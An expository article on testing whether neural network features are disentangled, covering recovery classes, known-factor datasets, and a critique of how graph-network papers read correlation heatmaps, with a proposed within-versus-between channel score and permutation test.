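# Testing whether a neural network's hidden features separate into independent factors

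## What it means for features to separate into factors

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers and computes its output from that list. The list is the network's representation of the input, and each number in it is a feature. In a disentangled representation, separate features encode separate properties of the data.

Suppose a program draws images of a single disc on a plain background, choosing the disc's size, horizontal position and colour for each image. These three variables, which generate the image, are the factors. The program stores their values, so a tester can look them up. If a network has three features, and one follows only size, another only position and the third only colour, its representation is disentangled. If instead one feature equals size plus position and another equals size minus position, both are mixed. Size and position can still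 be recovered, since half the sum of the two features gives the size and half their difference gives the position, but neither feature alone has a meaning that a person could express in one word.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe a general setting where a random draw fixes the factors and a second process then produces the observation from them. They note that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted. Most papers share the intuition that a change in one factor should change one feature, or one group of features.

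Researchers hoped such features would help them understand networks. If a feature carries only one factor, a person can name the feature, use it to read the factor's value for a new input, and change that factor without affecting the others. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, give the example of face images, with separate features for face size, hairstyle, eye colour and expression.

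### Uncorrelated and independent

Many tests start from the correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how nearly two variables follow a straight line. For variables X and Y it is

corr(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (sd(X) · sd(Y)),

where sd is the standard deviation and the covariance, cov(X, Y), is the average of (X − mean of X) · (Y − mean of Y). A value of 1 means an exact rising line, −1 an exact falling line, and 0 no linear relation at all, in which case X and Y are uncorrelated. A feature that never changes has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlations are undefined. Trained networks do contain such dead features, and a tester has to drop them first.

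Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. X and Y are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other, so their joint probability factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y). Independent variables with finite variance are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can be dependent. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) gives a short counterexample in which Z₁ follows a standard normal distribution and Z₂ = Z₁² + noise. Values of Z₁ with equal size and opposite sign raise Z₂ by the same amount, so their effects cancel in the covariance and the correlation is exactly zero. The variables are still dependent, because a large Z₂ is good evidence that Z₁ is far from zero.

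A low correlation between two features does not show that they carry different factors. For example, if an object's orientation is spread evenly over the full circle, a feature that holds its sine and another that holds its cosine have zero correlation, although both carry orientation. For the same reason, a block pattern, in which features correlate strongly within groups and weakly between them, does not show that the groups carry different factors.

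Even fully independent features may not match the true factors. If two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, are each standard normal, rotating them by 45 degrees and flipping one sign gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent standard normal variables, but each contains both factors in equal parts. Locatello and colleagues prove that for any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible functions preserve the joint distribution while making every output depend on every input. A network trained only on unlabelled images therefore cannot distinguish the true factors from a thoroughly mixed version, because both produce the same images with the same frequencies.

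The theorem does not rule out success in practice, as the paper that proves it acknowledges, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit. But the theorem does mean that evidence for disentanglement must come from something other than the features' independence. Either the tester compares the features with known factors, or someone states assumptions under which the factors are identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions together determine them up to a specified set of changes.

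### Three properties under one word

"Disentangled" combines three properties that can hold or fail separately: each feature carries at most one factor, each factor appears in only one feature, and the factors are easy to read out of the representation. Eastwood and Williams treat these as separate criteria. Ridgeway and Mozer developed nearly the same list in parallel, under other names, in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (2018). *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a review of the available scores, uses Ridgeway and Mozer's names. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) later split ease of readout into two properties.

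| Property | Eastwood and Williams | Ridgeway and Mozer; Carbonneau and colleagues | Eastwood and colleagues (*DCI-ES*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature carries at most one factor | disentanglement | modularity | disentanglement |
| Each factor sits in one feature | completeness | compactness | completeness |
| The factors are easy to read out | informativeness | explicitness | informativeness (how much a predictor can recover), explicitness (how simple the predictor can be) |

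In papers, a score called "disentanglement" usually measures only the property in the top row of the table, so a high score is possible even when factors are spread over many features or missing from the representation.

An artificial example shows that a network can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the disc has 6 sizes (0 to 5) and 32 positions (0 to 31), with every combination equally common. A network could store both in one feature as 32 × size + position, a whole number from 0 to 191. Each factor is then stored in a single feature, as completeness requires, but that feature encodes both factors. The best linear formula recovers about 97% of the variance of size but only about 3% of the variance of position, while dividing by 32 recovers both exactly, with size as the quotient and position as the remainder.

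In the opposite case, a factor spreads over several features that carry nothing else. This is more common and less of a defect. Ridgeway and Mozer argue that compactness should not be part of the definition. Their example is an object's orientation. A single number from 0 to 360 degrees puts 359 and 1 at opposite ends of the scale, although the two views look almost alike, whereas the pair (sine, cosine) keeps similar orientations close together. They also warn that if training forces a network into the smallest possible code, it may get stuck in a poor solution that a little redundancy would have let it avoid. However, they grant that compactness makes a representation easier to interpret.

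Eastwood and Williams kept completeness as a criterion but ran into the same difficulty. They trained several networks with ten features each on rendered images of a teapot. InfoGAN, the image-generating network with the highest completeness in their comparison, still used three features for the direction the teapot faced. Several features in their networks resembled the sine or cosine of that angle. Carbonneau and colleagues extend the point to complex factors such as facial expression, which a single number is unlikely to describe. When interpreting a network, it is therefore sensible to examine the factor before counting a low completeness score as a failure.

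How easily the factors can be read out of a representation depends on the kind of predictor the tester trains. Eastwood and colleagues compare three hypothetical representations. A noisy copy of the factors does well with a linear predictor, but the noise limits how well any predictor can do. Raw pixels do badly with a linear predictor but overtake the noisy copy once the predictor is flexible enough. An even linear mix of the factors lets a linear predictor recover all of them perfectly, but it gets the worst possible disentanglement score, 0, because every feature carries every factor. This is why they distinguish the amount of information in a representation from how easy it is to use. A test that reports only how well a large network predicts the factors mostly measures whether the information is present at all, and it may be present in the raw pixels too.

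### Recovery classes

Every test allows the features to differ from the factors in certain ways, because a network cannot recover choices such as whether the program measured size in pixels or centimetres, or which factor it listed first. The set of allowed changes is the test's recovery class, which most papers call an "equivalence class". Under Joshi and colleagues' definition, features separate into factors when the map from factors to features, through the rendering process and then the network, belongs to this class.

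Suppose there are n factors, z₁ to zₙ, and n features, y₁ to yₙ. Let p be a reordering of the numbers 1 to n, so that feature j corresponds to factor p(j).

Reordering and rescaling is the strictest class in common use:

yⱼ = aⱼ · zₚ₍ⱼ₎, with every aⱼ ≠ 0.

The features may represent the factors in a different order, at different scales and with flipped signs. In the disc example, (3 × position, −colour, 0.5 × size) passes. If the tester first standardises all factors and features to mean 0 and variance 1, only the order and signs can still differ, and Eastwood and colleagues define the class in that form.

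A separate nonlinear change to each factor, or elementwise recovery, allows more:

yⱼ = hⱼ(zₚ₍ⱼ₎), with every hⱼ an invertible function of one variable.

Papers usually also require hⱼ to be smooth. A feature equal to the cube of the size qualifies, because taking the cube root recovers the size. A feature equal to the square of a factor that ranges from −1 to 1 does not qualify, because squaring removes the sign.

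An invertible linear mix gives up the link between single features and single factors:

y = Az + b, with A an invertible n × n matrix and b a fixed vector.

The features "size plus position" and "size minus position" each mix two factors. Joshi and colleagues measure mixing by the condition number of A, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, and treat a value of 1 as unmixed. This criterion is too loose for practical use, because a 45-degree rotation has a condition number of exactly 1 and mixes two factors as evenly as possible. A tester should therefore look at the entries of A.

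Recovery by groups puts the link back at a coarser level. Split the factors into groups u₁ to uₘ and the features into groups g₁ to gₘ, and let p now reorder the groups:

gₖ = Hₖ(uₚ₍ₖ₎), with every Hₖ invertible.

Each group of features may be any invertible function of its matching group of factors, but it may not depend on factors from other groups. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives this formula alongside the elementwise one and describes the outcome as recovering modules instead of single variables. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues apply the definition to just one group. They study networks trained on pairs of images, an original and an altered copy, and use "content" to mean the factors that the alteration leaves unchanged. A group of features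 recovers the content c if it equals h(c) for some invertible function h, so that it contains all the information about the content and nothing else.

These classes nest only in part. A match up to reordering and rescaling also satisfies each of the looser definitions. Elementwise recovery and linear mixing overlap, but neither contains the other. Cubing each factor is elementwise but not linear, and adding one factor to another is linear but not elementwise. Recovery by groups is the same as elementwise recovery when every group has one factor, and it allows any invertible change when one group holds all the factors. A claim of recovery by groups therefore means little without the number and sizes of the groups.

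The formulas also assume as many features as factors, which is rarely true of real networks. When there are more features than factors, Joshi and colleagues ask whether some subset of the features, equal in number to the factors it recovers, satisfies the definition, and ignore the rest. If two features hold the sine and cosine of an angle, the definition must be relaxed further, because neither feature alone determines the angle. The natural requirement is that the two together determine it.

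For interpretability, the relevant unit may be a group of features. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) note that sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions) can split one concept over several features. They also note that methods that look for whole groups of directions typically find visual concepts of two to four dimensions. Two training runs may then represent the same group in different internal coordinates. The researchers study which changes of coordinates preserve the meaning of an intervention that sets a concept by setting a whole group to chosen values. They prove that invertible changes within groups, followed by a reordering of coordinates that carries the assignment of groups to concepts along with it, preserve every correspondence between groups and concepts.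 Any other change breaks at least one correspondence, though a particular one may survive.

The smallest example has two features, each 0 or 1 and each standing for its own concept. An experimenter can set the first concept to 0 by fixing the first feature at 0. Suppose a new feature then replaces the first, equal to 1 when the two original features differ and 0 when they agree. Setting the first concept to 0 now requires copying the second feature's value into the new one, which no fixed setting can do. So a person can safely label and set a whole group of features, but a label on one feature within the group may hold for only a single training run.

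### Naming the class before choosing a score

Each common score assumes a particular recovery class, so a tester who uses the wrong score can fail a good representation or pass a bad one. In the earlier example, the features are "size plus position" and "size minus position", where size and position are independent and have equal variance. With a linear predictor, R², the share of a factor's variance that the predictor recovers, is 1. This score is appropriate if the aim was recovery up to a linear mix, but misleading if the aim was one factor per feature. MCC, which pairs each factor with one feature and averages their correlations, is about 0.71 for the same features.

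A test can also score a network too low. If a factor follows a normal distribution and a feature equals its cube, their ordinary correlation is about 0.77, although the feature determines the factor completely. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, gives 1. A tester who had stated that the goal was elementwise recovery would know to use ranks. Similarly, if a proof guarantees recovery only up to a linear mix, a network that fully meets that guarantee may still get a low one-to-one score.

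Eastwood and colleagues connect the classes to the properties in the table. With equally many features and factors, perfect disentanglement, completeness and informativeness imply elementwise recovery. If explicitness is also perfect, and the simplest predictor allowed is linear, this narrows to recovery up to order and sign. Perfect informativeness and explicitness alone give only an invertible linear mix. The connection requires the tester's measure of a feature's importance to be zero exactly when the predictor ignores that feature. Measures that average over many inputs can violate this condition, because a feature's effects may cancel if it helps on some inputs and hurts on others.

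### How factors depend on one another

Relations among the factors themselves also affect what a tester can conclude. In the simplest case the factors are independent, as when the program picks the disc's size without regard to its colour, but in collected data they seldom are. Carbonneau and colleagues use fruit to illustrate the difference between conceptual and statistical independence. A fruit's type and colour are different concepts, but in a set of photographs one largely predicts the other, so a feature that tracks colour will also carry information about type.

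Joshi and colleagues add exact laws to the list, and illustrate all of this with an electrical circuit. Current flows through a resistor, and sensors record the state of the circuit. Four factors describe it: the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. An instrument can measure each of them separately, but two laws connect them:

R = R₀ · (1 + α · (T − T₀)) and V = I · R,

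where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a constant of the material. Once T and I have values, R follows from T, and V follows from I and R. The list has four entries and two degrees of freedom. In general, n factors under k independent laws of this kind have n − k degrees of freedom.

Two factors can be correlated and still count as two. If a thermostat makes the current I tend to rise or fall with the temperature T, the two become correlated, but each can still vary while the other stays fixed. Under an exact law, by contrast, the values of the other factors determine the remaining one. Correlated factors distort several of the usual scores.

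More than one set of features could count as full recovery of the circuit. A network with features for only T and I keeps all the information, because the other quantities can be computed from those two using the circuit's laws. An additional feature for V is not an error either, since V is a real quantity and Ohm's law was not part of the network's training. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on its intended use and cannot be determined from the representation alone. Before reporting that "two of four factors are missing", a tester should check whether those two could vary independently of the others.

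A correlation matrix can miss a rule that relates the factors. For example, suppose two factors are independent and each averages zero, and a third is their product. All three pairwise correlations are then zero, but the values of any two factors determine the third as long as neither value is 0.

### Data with known factors

Testing for this separation requires data whose factors are known, usually rendered images. The most familiar set is *dSprites*, by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017). It contains 737,280 small black-and-white images, each showing one flat shape, and covers every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions exactly once. Its documentation lists colour as a sixth factor, but the shape is always white, so only five factors vary and a score averaged over six would include a constant. The orientations cover the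 full circle, so even this simple set has a factor that a single feature represents poorly.

Shapes3D, which Burgess and Kim (2018) released as *3D Shapes Dataset*, shows an object in a coloured room. Six factors vary: the hues of the floor, wall and object (10 values each), the object's size (8) and shape (4), and the orientation (15). One image for each combination makes 480,000. Because both sets contain every combination once, their factors are exactly independent over the whole set. This makes results easy to interpret but also makes them look better, since a network never has to separate factors that tend to occur together.

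Some researchers have built harder datasets. Locatello and colleagues made versions of dSprites with random colours, with noisy backgrounds, and with patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shape, so that the listed factors no longer determine the whole image. Von Kügelgen and colleagues introduced Causal3DIdent, which shows seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight and makes the object's properties depend on other factors. For instance, a hare's colour centres on the hues of the background and the spotlight, like camouflage.

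Synthetic data gives testers still more control because they can switch the dependence between factors on and off. Von Kügelgen and colleagues drew five content factors and five style factors (those that the altered copy may change) from normal distributions, passed them through a small fixed network to produce observations, and trained a second network on those observations. In every setting the learned features predicted the content almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. For style, R² was 0.07 when all factors were independent and every style factor changed between the two copies, but 0.80 when style depended on content and the factors within each group were also correlated. Their theorem implies that features which recover the content can depend on style only through the content, so the features probably predicted style in the second case because content had itself become a good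 guide to style.

Joshi and colleagues do not train a representation. They sample the factors, compute the features from them with a formula of a known class, such as a rescaling or a linear mix, and calculate the score from both. A wrong value then points to a problem with the score or the sample size, because there was no training run that could have failed.

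## Drawing and reading a feature correlation heatmap

The simplest test is a correlation heatmap, which needs only the features and no known factors. It is a square grid with a row and a column for every feature, and the colour of each cell gives the correlation between its two features. Many networks that aim at disentanglement have channels, groups of features that the design sets aside for one factor each. If the channels work as intended, features in the same channel should vary together and features in different channels should vary separately. Strong correlations within channels appear as bright square blocks along the diagonal.

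The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained network on inputs that it did not see in training. Store the features in a table with one row per input and one column per feature.
2. Drop the dead features, those that never change, and note how many each channel lost.
3. Compute the correlation for every pair of remaining features. With 64 features there are 64 · 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs.
4. Take absolute values. Whether a feature rises or falls with a factor is usually an accident of training, so a correlation of −0.8 counts as much as one of 0.8.
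5. Put the features in channel order, with all of channel 1 first, then all of channel 2, and so on.
6. Plot the grid on a colour scale from 0 to 1, and use the same scale for every network in the comparison.

### DisenGCN and its eight blocks

In graph research, this way of reading a heatmap goes back to *Disentangled Graph Convolutional Networks* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2019). A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as people joined by friendships. An ordinary graph convolutional network, or GCN, computes a node's features from the node's own data and that of its neighbours, without distinguishing between kinds of neighbour. But a person may have some friends from work and others from school. The paper's network, DisenGCN, tries to sort the neighbours by the reason for the link and has one channel for each reason.

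The sorting works as follows for a node u. For u and for each neighbour v, the network computes one short vector per channel, z(u,k) or z(v,k). To do so it applies a linear map that belongs to channel k, replaces negative values with zero and scales the result to length 1. The channel's summary of the node, c(k), starts out equal to z(u,k). The network then divides each neighbour among the channels in shares that add up to 1:

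share(v,k) = exp(z(v,k) · c(k) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z(v,j) · c(j) / τ).

A neighbour therefore counts most in the channel where it most resembles the current summary, and a smaller τ makes the division sharper. Next, the network updates each summary to

c(k) = z(u,k) + Σᵥ share(v,k) · z(v,k)

and rescales it to length 1. It repeats the two steps, seven times in the experiments. The final summaries, placed end to end, are the node's representation.

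To see what the channels pick up, Ma and colleagues built a graph with known factors. They drew eight random graphs on the same 1,000 nodes, each with its own 16 communities. In each graph, two nodes are linked with probability p if they share a community, and with a probability of about 3 in 100,000 if they don't. The researchers then combined the eight graphs into one, without labelling which graph each edge came from. They tuned p so that a node has about 40 neighbours on average, about five from each of the eight graphs. A factor in this data is a node's community in one of the eight graphs, a variable with 16 unordered values.

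The network takes each node's list of neighbours as input and learns to predict all eight of the node's communities. The factor values therefore serve as training labels, but nothing assigns each factor to a particular channel.

The heatmap covers 64 features, divided into eight channels of eight. Ma and colleagues saw eight clear blocks on the diagonal and concluded that the channels were "likely capturing mutually exclusive information". They show the same plot for an ordinary GCN beside it. They do not say whether the plots use nodes whose labels they held out of training.

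The word "likely" is justified. On graphs with eight factors, DisenGCN's average micro-F1 (a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false labels) was 54.6, against 46.6 for the GCN. DisenGCN clearly did better, but a network that gets so many communities wrong can hardly be recording each factor precisely in its own channel. Ma and colleagues also varied the number of channels and found that prediction was best at around eight. This is arguably better evidence of a link between channels and factors than the number of blocks in the heatmap, because choosing the number of channels also limits how many blocks can appear.

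### How the reading spread

A year later, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2020) stated the conclusion more strongly in *Factorizable Graph Convolutional Networks*. Their network, FactorGCN, processes a whole graph at once. It gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 in each of several "factor graphs", gathers information from neighbours separately in each factor graph, and joins the results. During training, an additional classifier pushes the factor graphs to differ. Each test graph had 15 nodes and was made by merging half of a fixed set of known shapes, such as a balanced tree. The network had to identify the shapes in each graph.

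Yang and colleagues drew heatmaps on test data for FactorGCN and several other networks. They judged the features of a GCN and of a plain network that ignores edges to be entangled. The features of GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, looked more independent. FactorGCN's features showed a more block-wise pattern, and the researchers concluded that they "have indeed been disentangled". In a separate test, they matched the learned factor graphs to the true ones numerically. Accuracy did not closely follow how independent the features looked. FactorGCN had the highest micro-F1, 0.995 out of 1, but the GCN and the plain network reached 0.947 and 0.940 with entangled features, while GAT reached only 0.923.

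Several later papers used the same kind of heatmap and interpreted it the same way. In *LGD-GCN*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2021) followed DisenGCN's procedure with four random graphs. Their network adds links between nodes that are far apart in the graph but similar within a channel. On test nodes, they found that its heatmap had clearer blocks than DisenGCN's, and that the blocks were denser in the second layer than in the first. The blocks weakened when they removed the module that uses the added links. They took these results as evidence of better interpretability.

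*Learning Network Representations with Disentangled Graph Auto-Encoder* (Fan and Gao, 2024) also used four random graphs, but its network, DVGA, was trained to reconstruct the edges and was not given the communities. The heatmap of DVGA's 64 features showed four blocks, while the heatmap for VGAE, a standard graph auto-encoder used for comparison, did not. Fan and Gao's conclusion repeats the phrase about mutually exclusive information almost word for word. Their result is more interesting than DisenGCN's in one respect, because the factors could not have come from the training labels. However, the training objective included a term that rewards independence between channels, which partly accounts for the low correlations between them.

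In *Variational Disentangled Graph Auto-Encoders for Link Prediction*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a similar penalty, on the mutual information between channels (how much one channel reveals about another). They tested their network, VDGAE, on a graph with five communities of 500 nodes and counted each community as a factor. The correlation heatmap of the 5 × 8 features showed five blocks, from which they concluded that the network successfully distinguishes five factors. But every node in this graph belongs to exactly one community, so the data has one factor with five values. Even if the channels separated the communities perfectly, each holding a yes-or-no indicator of one community, these indicators would correlate at −0.25 rather than zero, because membership of one community rules out the others.

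Two papers used heatmaps this way on real graphs, whose true factors are unknown. In *Link Prediction on Heterophilic Graphs via Disentangled Representation Learning*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2022) plotted 160 features, in five channels of 32, for a network of Wikipedia pages called Chameleon. They took the five blocks in the heatmap as a sign that their network, DisenLink, produces independent factors. But they had set the number of channels to five themselves, and without true factors for comparison, the blocks could not have shown that five was wrong.

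*Disentangled Generative Graph Representation Learning* (Hu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses Cora, a graph of 2,708 research papers and their citations. The version accepted for publication in March 2026 plots the correlations among 512 features of a network called DiGGR, with the number of factors set to four, and describes the representation only as "partially disentangled". It also reports SEPIN, a score for how separate individual features are, over five training runs. The heatmap for the comparison network, GraphMAE, shows correlations almost everywhere, while DiGGR's shows rough blocks. The networks' SEPIN scores are much closer than the heatmaps suggest. In thousandths, they are 0.71 and 0.67 over all features, and 3.98 and 3.79 for the single best feature, where the gap is well within GraphMAE's standard deviation of 0.70 across runs. The heatmaps and scores can both be right, because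 SEPIN ignores how the features are grouped.

| Paper | Data behind the heatmap | Known factors? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (DisenGCN) | sum of eight random graphs | yes, eight | GCN |
| Yang and colleagues (FactorGCN) | merged small graphs | yes, the merged shapes | plain network, GCN, GAT |
| Guo and colleagues (LGD-GCN) | sum of four random graphs | yes, four | DisenGCN; own network without one module |
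| Zhou and colleagues (DisenLink) | Wikipedia pages (Chameleon) | no | own network without neighbour selection |
| Fu and colleagues (VDGAE) | one graph with five communities | yes, but one factor with five values | linear model, VGAE, own network without penalty |
| Fan and Gao (DVGA) | sum of four random graphs | yes, four | VGAE |
| Hu and colleagues (DiGGR) | citations (Cora) | no | GraphMAE |

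A "yes" in the third column means less than it seems to, because the heatmap never uses the factor values.

### Turning the picture into a number

All seven papers judge the blocks by eye, and the same design can look different from one paper to the next. DisenGCN has clear blocks in Ma and colleagues' plot, but Guo and colleagues present it as the weaker case. When Fu and colleagues removed the penalty from their network, which they say turns its encoder into DisenGCN, the clear blocks of the full version disappeared. These results need not conflict, because the graphs differ and Fu and colleagues trained on edges instead of communities. But without a numerical measure, we can't tell how large the differences are.

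A simple score compares correlations within channels to correlations between them. Write r(i,j) for the correlation between features i and j, and let

W = the mean of |r(i,j)| over all pairs in the same channel,

B = the mean of |r(i,j)| over all pairs in different channels,

D = W − B.

W has to exclude the diagonal of the grid, where each feature is correlated with itself. In a block of eight features, the diagonal fills 8 of the 64 cells with ones, which would raise the average to 0.125 even if all other correlations in the block were zero. The report should include W and B alongside D, because values of 0.9 and 0.6 give the same D as 0.35 and 0.05, but in the first case the channels overlap heavily.

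To judge whether D is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the features among the channels, keeping the correlations and the channel sizes fixed. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, whose D is at least as large as the real D. A small p-value means the channels group correlated features together better than a random grouping would.

Suppose a network has six features in two channels, A and B, with these absolute correlations:

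| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.8 | – | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – | 0.8 |
| B3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | – |

The six pairs within channels add up to 4.2, so their mean is W = 0.7. The nine pairs between channels add up to 1.8, so their mean is B = 0.2, and the difference is D = W − B = 0.5. The two blocks would be obvious on a heatmap.

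There are 20 ways to choose three of the six features for channel A, but only ten different splits, because swapping the channel names doesn't change a split. Apart from the real split, each one swaps one feature of A for one of B. The best of these nine swaps A3 and B1. Its pairs within channels add up to 2.5 and its pairs between channels to 3.5, so D = 0.417 − 0.389, or about 0.03. The worst swaps A2 and B2 and has D = −0.14. The real split has the highest D of the ten, so the p-value is 1/10 = 0.1.

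With two channels of three features each, the p-value can't fall below 0.1, even if every correlation is 1 inside both channels and 0 everywhere else, so a test at the usual threshold of 0.05 can never succeed. Two channels of four allow 35 splits and a smallest p-value of about 0.03, and three channels of three allow 280, for about 0.004. DisenGCN's eight channels of eight allow far too many splits to list, so the tester draws a random sample of them instead. With 9,999 random shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that match or beat the real D) / 10,000.

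With so many features, even a difference too small to matter can have a tiny p-value, so D is more informative than the p-value.

### Channel order or clustered order

Step 5 of the procedure fixes the order of the features before anyone has seen the correlations. A clustering algorithm would instead place correlated features next to each other, which makes real groups easier to find but also creates groups out of noise. With 64 unrelated, normally distributed features and only 25 samples, the largest of the 2,016 correlations will usually exceed 0.6 by chance, and clustering will gather such pairs along the diagonal. With 1,000 independent samples, the largest would be about 0.11, too faint to mislead many people.

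Clustering also invalidates the shuffling test if both use the same data. In the example with six features, an algorithm that picks the split with the largest D will always produce a p-value of 0.1, the lowest possible, whatever the correlations are. A tester who has to use clustering can find the groups on one half of the samples and compute D and the p-value on the other half.

A GCN has no channels, and its features come in an arbitrary order. Even if its 64 features fell into eight clear groups, the members of each group would be scattered across the heatmap and no blocks would appear. The comparison in Ma and colleagues' paper is therefore lopsided, as are those with VGAE and GraphMAE, because only one of the two heatmaps has an order that could reveal groups. A fairer comparison would cluster the features of both networks in the same way, with the split into halves. Guo and colleagues'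 comparison with DisenGCN avoids the problem because both networks have channels.

### The untrained network

A network with channels can easily pass a test against random groupings, because its design alone can make features in a channel vary together. In DisenGCN, all features of a channel use the same neighbour shares. Each channel is also rescaled to length 1, so the squares of its eight features add up to 1, and one can grow only if others shrink. If the eight squares have equal variance, their correlations average −1/7, about −0.14, whatever the weights are. The features themselves are never negative, and their correlations tend to be negative too. Taking absolute values hides the minus sign, and no comparable constraint links features in different channels.

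An easy remedy is to give the same network random weights, run it on the same inputs, and compute D again. Only the rise in D from the untrained to the trained network is a result of learning.

None of the seven comparisons includes an untrained network as a control. The closest is Zhou and colleagues' test of a trained DisenLink without the step that assigns each neighbour to a single channel. The correlations became mixed, although the network still had its five channels, so having channels does not guarantee blocks. But the removed step makes each channel average over a different set of neighbours, which might well produce blocks before any training. Testing an untrained DisenLink with the step in place would show whether it does.

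### How many training runs

A heatmap shows one trained network, and another run from different random starting weights may give a different picture. The papers account for this when reporting accuracy. Ma and colleagues averaged 30 or 100 runs for their results on real graphs, and Yang and colleagues averaged five. The papers don't show how their heatmaps vary between runs.

The tester should compute W, B and D separately for each run and report their mean and spread. These scores do not depend on how the channels are numbered. The tester should not average the correlation grids, because channel 3 in one run may correspond to channel 7 in another. Each trained network should be paired with an untrained network that has the same starting weights. If D were equally likely to rise or fall with training, the probability of it rising in all of five such pairs would be 1/32, or about 0.03. Thousands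 of shuffles within a single run cannot replace this comparison, because they do not show whether the result would recur in another run.

### Samples that depend on one another

The figures for chance correlations above assume independent samples. Nodes of one graph are not independent, because the network computes each node's features partly from its neighbours' data, and nodes in the same community share many neighbours. If two unrelated features are each nearly constant within every community, a thousand nodes in 16 communities supply only about 16 independent pairs of values. Chance correlations are then typically around 0.26 in magnitude, compared with about 0.03 for a thousand independent samples.

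The shuffling test does not solve this problem, because it moves features between channels without changing the correlations, so it cannot show whether they would reappear in another graph. With synthetic data, the tester can generate several graphs using the same procedure, train a network on each, and treat the graph as the unit of analysis. FactorGCN's data consists of many small, separate graphs, so the tester can treat each test graph as its own sample without training new networks.

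Holding out data is also harder within one graph. In DisenGCN's experiment, a test node's label is hidden during training, but the node still appears in its neighbours' inputs. A new graph would not work, because the network's inputs are lists of particular nodes and it has learned which communities those nodes belong to. The tester can instead keep the communities and resample all the edges, which gives the trained network new inputs that still match the communities it learned. The tester can do neither with a real graph such as Chameleon or Cora, so D is best reported as a description of that one graph.

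## What a block pattern leaves undecided

A network can produce two perfect blocks even though every feature mixes both factors. For example, the factors z₁ and z₂ could be the disc's size and horizontal position, independent of each other and each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. The network has two channels of eight features each. Every feature is a mix of the two factors plus its own random noise of variance 0.25. The mix is (z₁ + z₂)/√2 in channel A and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 in channel B.

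Two features in the same channel share a signal of variance 1 and each have a total variance of 1.25, so their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. For features in different channels, the covariance is half the variance of z₁ minus half the variance of z₂, which is zero. The scores are therefore W = 0.8, B = 0 and D = 0.8, and the heatmap shows two clean blocks. But each feature's correlation with both z₁ and z₂ is 0.63 in absolute value. Someone who labelled channel A "size" and turned it up would both enlarge the disc and shift it sideways.

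A correct network, with noisy copies of z₁ in channel A and of z₂ in channel B, has the same correlation matrix. If the factors and the noise follow normal distributions, the features of the two networks also have the same joint distribution. Any score that uses only the features must then rate the two networks equally, however many samples the tester collects.

A correct channel can also lack a block. Suppose a channel encodes the disc's horizontal and vertical coordinates. These are independent in dSprites, so if the channel has one feature for each, the two features have zero correlation. If it has four noisy copies of each coordinate, the heatmap shows two small blocks within the channel, and W falls from 0.8 to 0.34. W measures how much a channel's features repeat one another, which is not a requirement for disentanglement.

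### Removing correlation after training

Low correlation between features is also easy to obtain, because a linear change can remove it from any representation. Let C be the covariance matrix of the features f. It can be written as C = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each. The new features

y = Λ^(−1/2) · Uᵀ · (f − mean of f)

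all have variance 1 and zero correlation with one another. If the variance along some direction is zero, the tester drops that direction first. This operation, called whitening, works equally well on a trained network, an untrained one and raw pixels.

Whitening preserves all the information in a representation but separates the factors only by luck. Any rotation of the whitened features y is also uncorrelated, so every representation with at least two varying directions has infinitely many uncorrelated versions, and the correlations can't be used to tell which one matches the factors. A block pattern is almost as easy to produce. Repeating each whitened feature eight times with a little noise gives a clean block for each feature, even if the original features were pixels.

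### Dependence that correlation misses

Several stronger measures detect the nonlinear dependence that correlation misses, such as that between a variable and its square.

Mutual information is the average of log[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))], where a and b are the values of two channels. It is zero only if the channels are independent. If one channel holds z, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other holds z², their mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all the information in the second channel.

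The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between two channels without estimating probabilities. The tester tabulates how similar each pair of inputs is in channel A, makes the same table for channel B, and subtracts the row and column averages from both. HSIC is the sum of the products of matching cells, divided by (n − 1)² for n inputs. It is large when inputs that are similar in one channel are also similar in the other.

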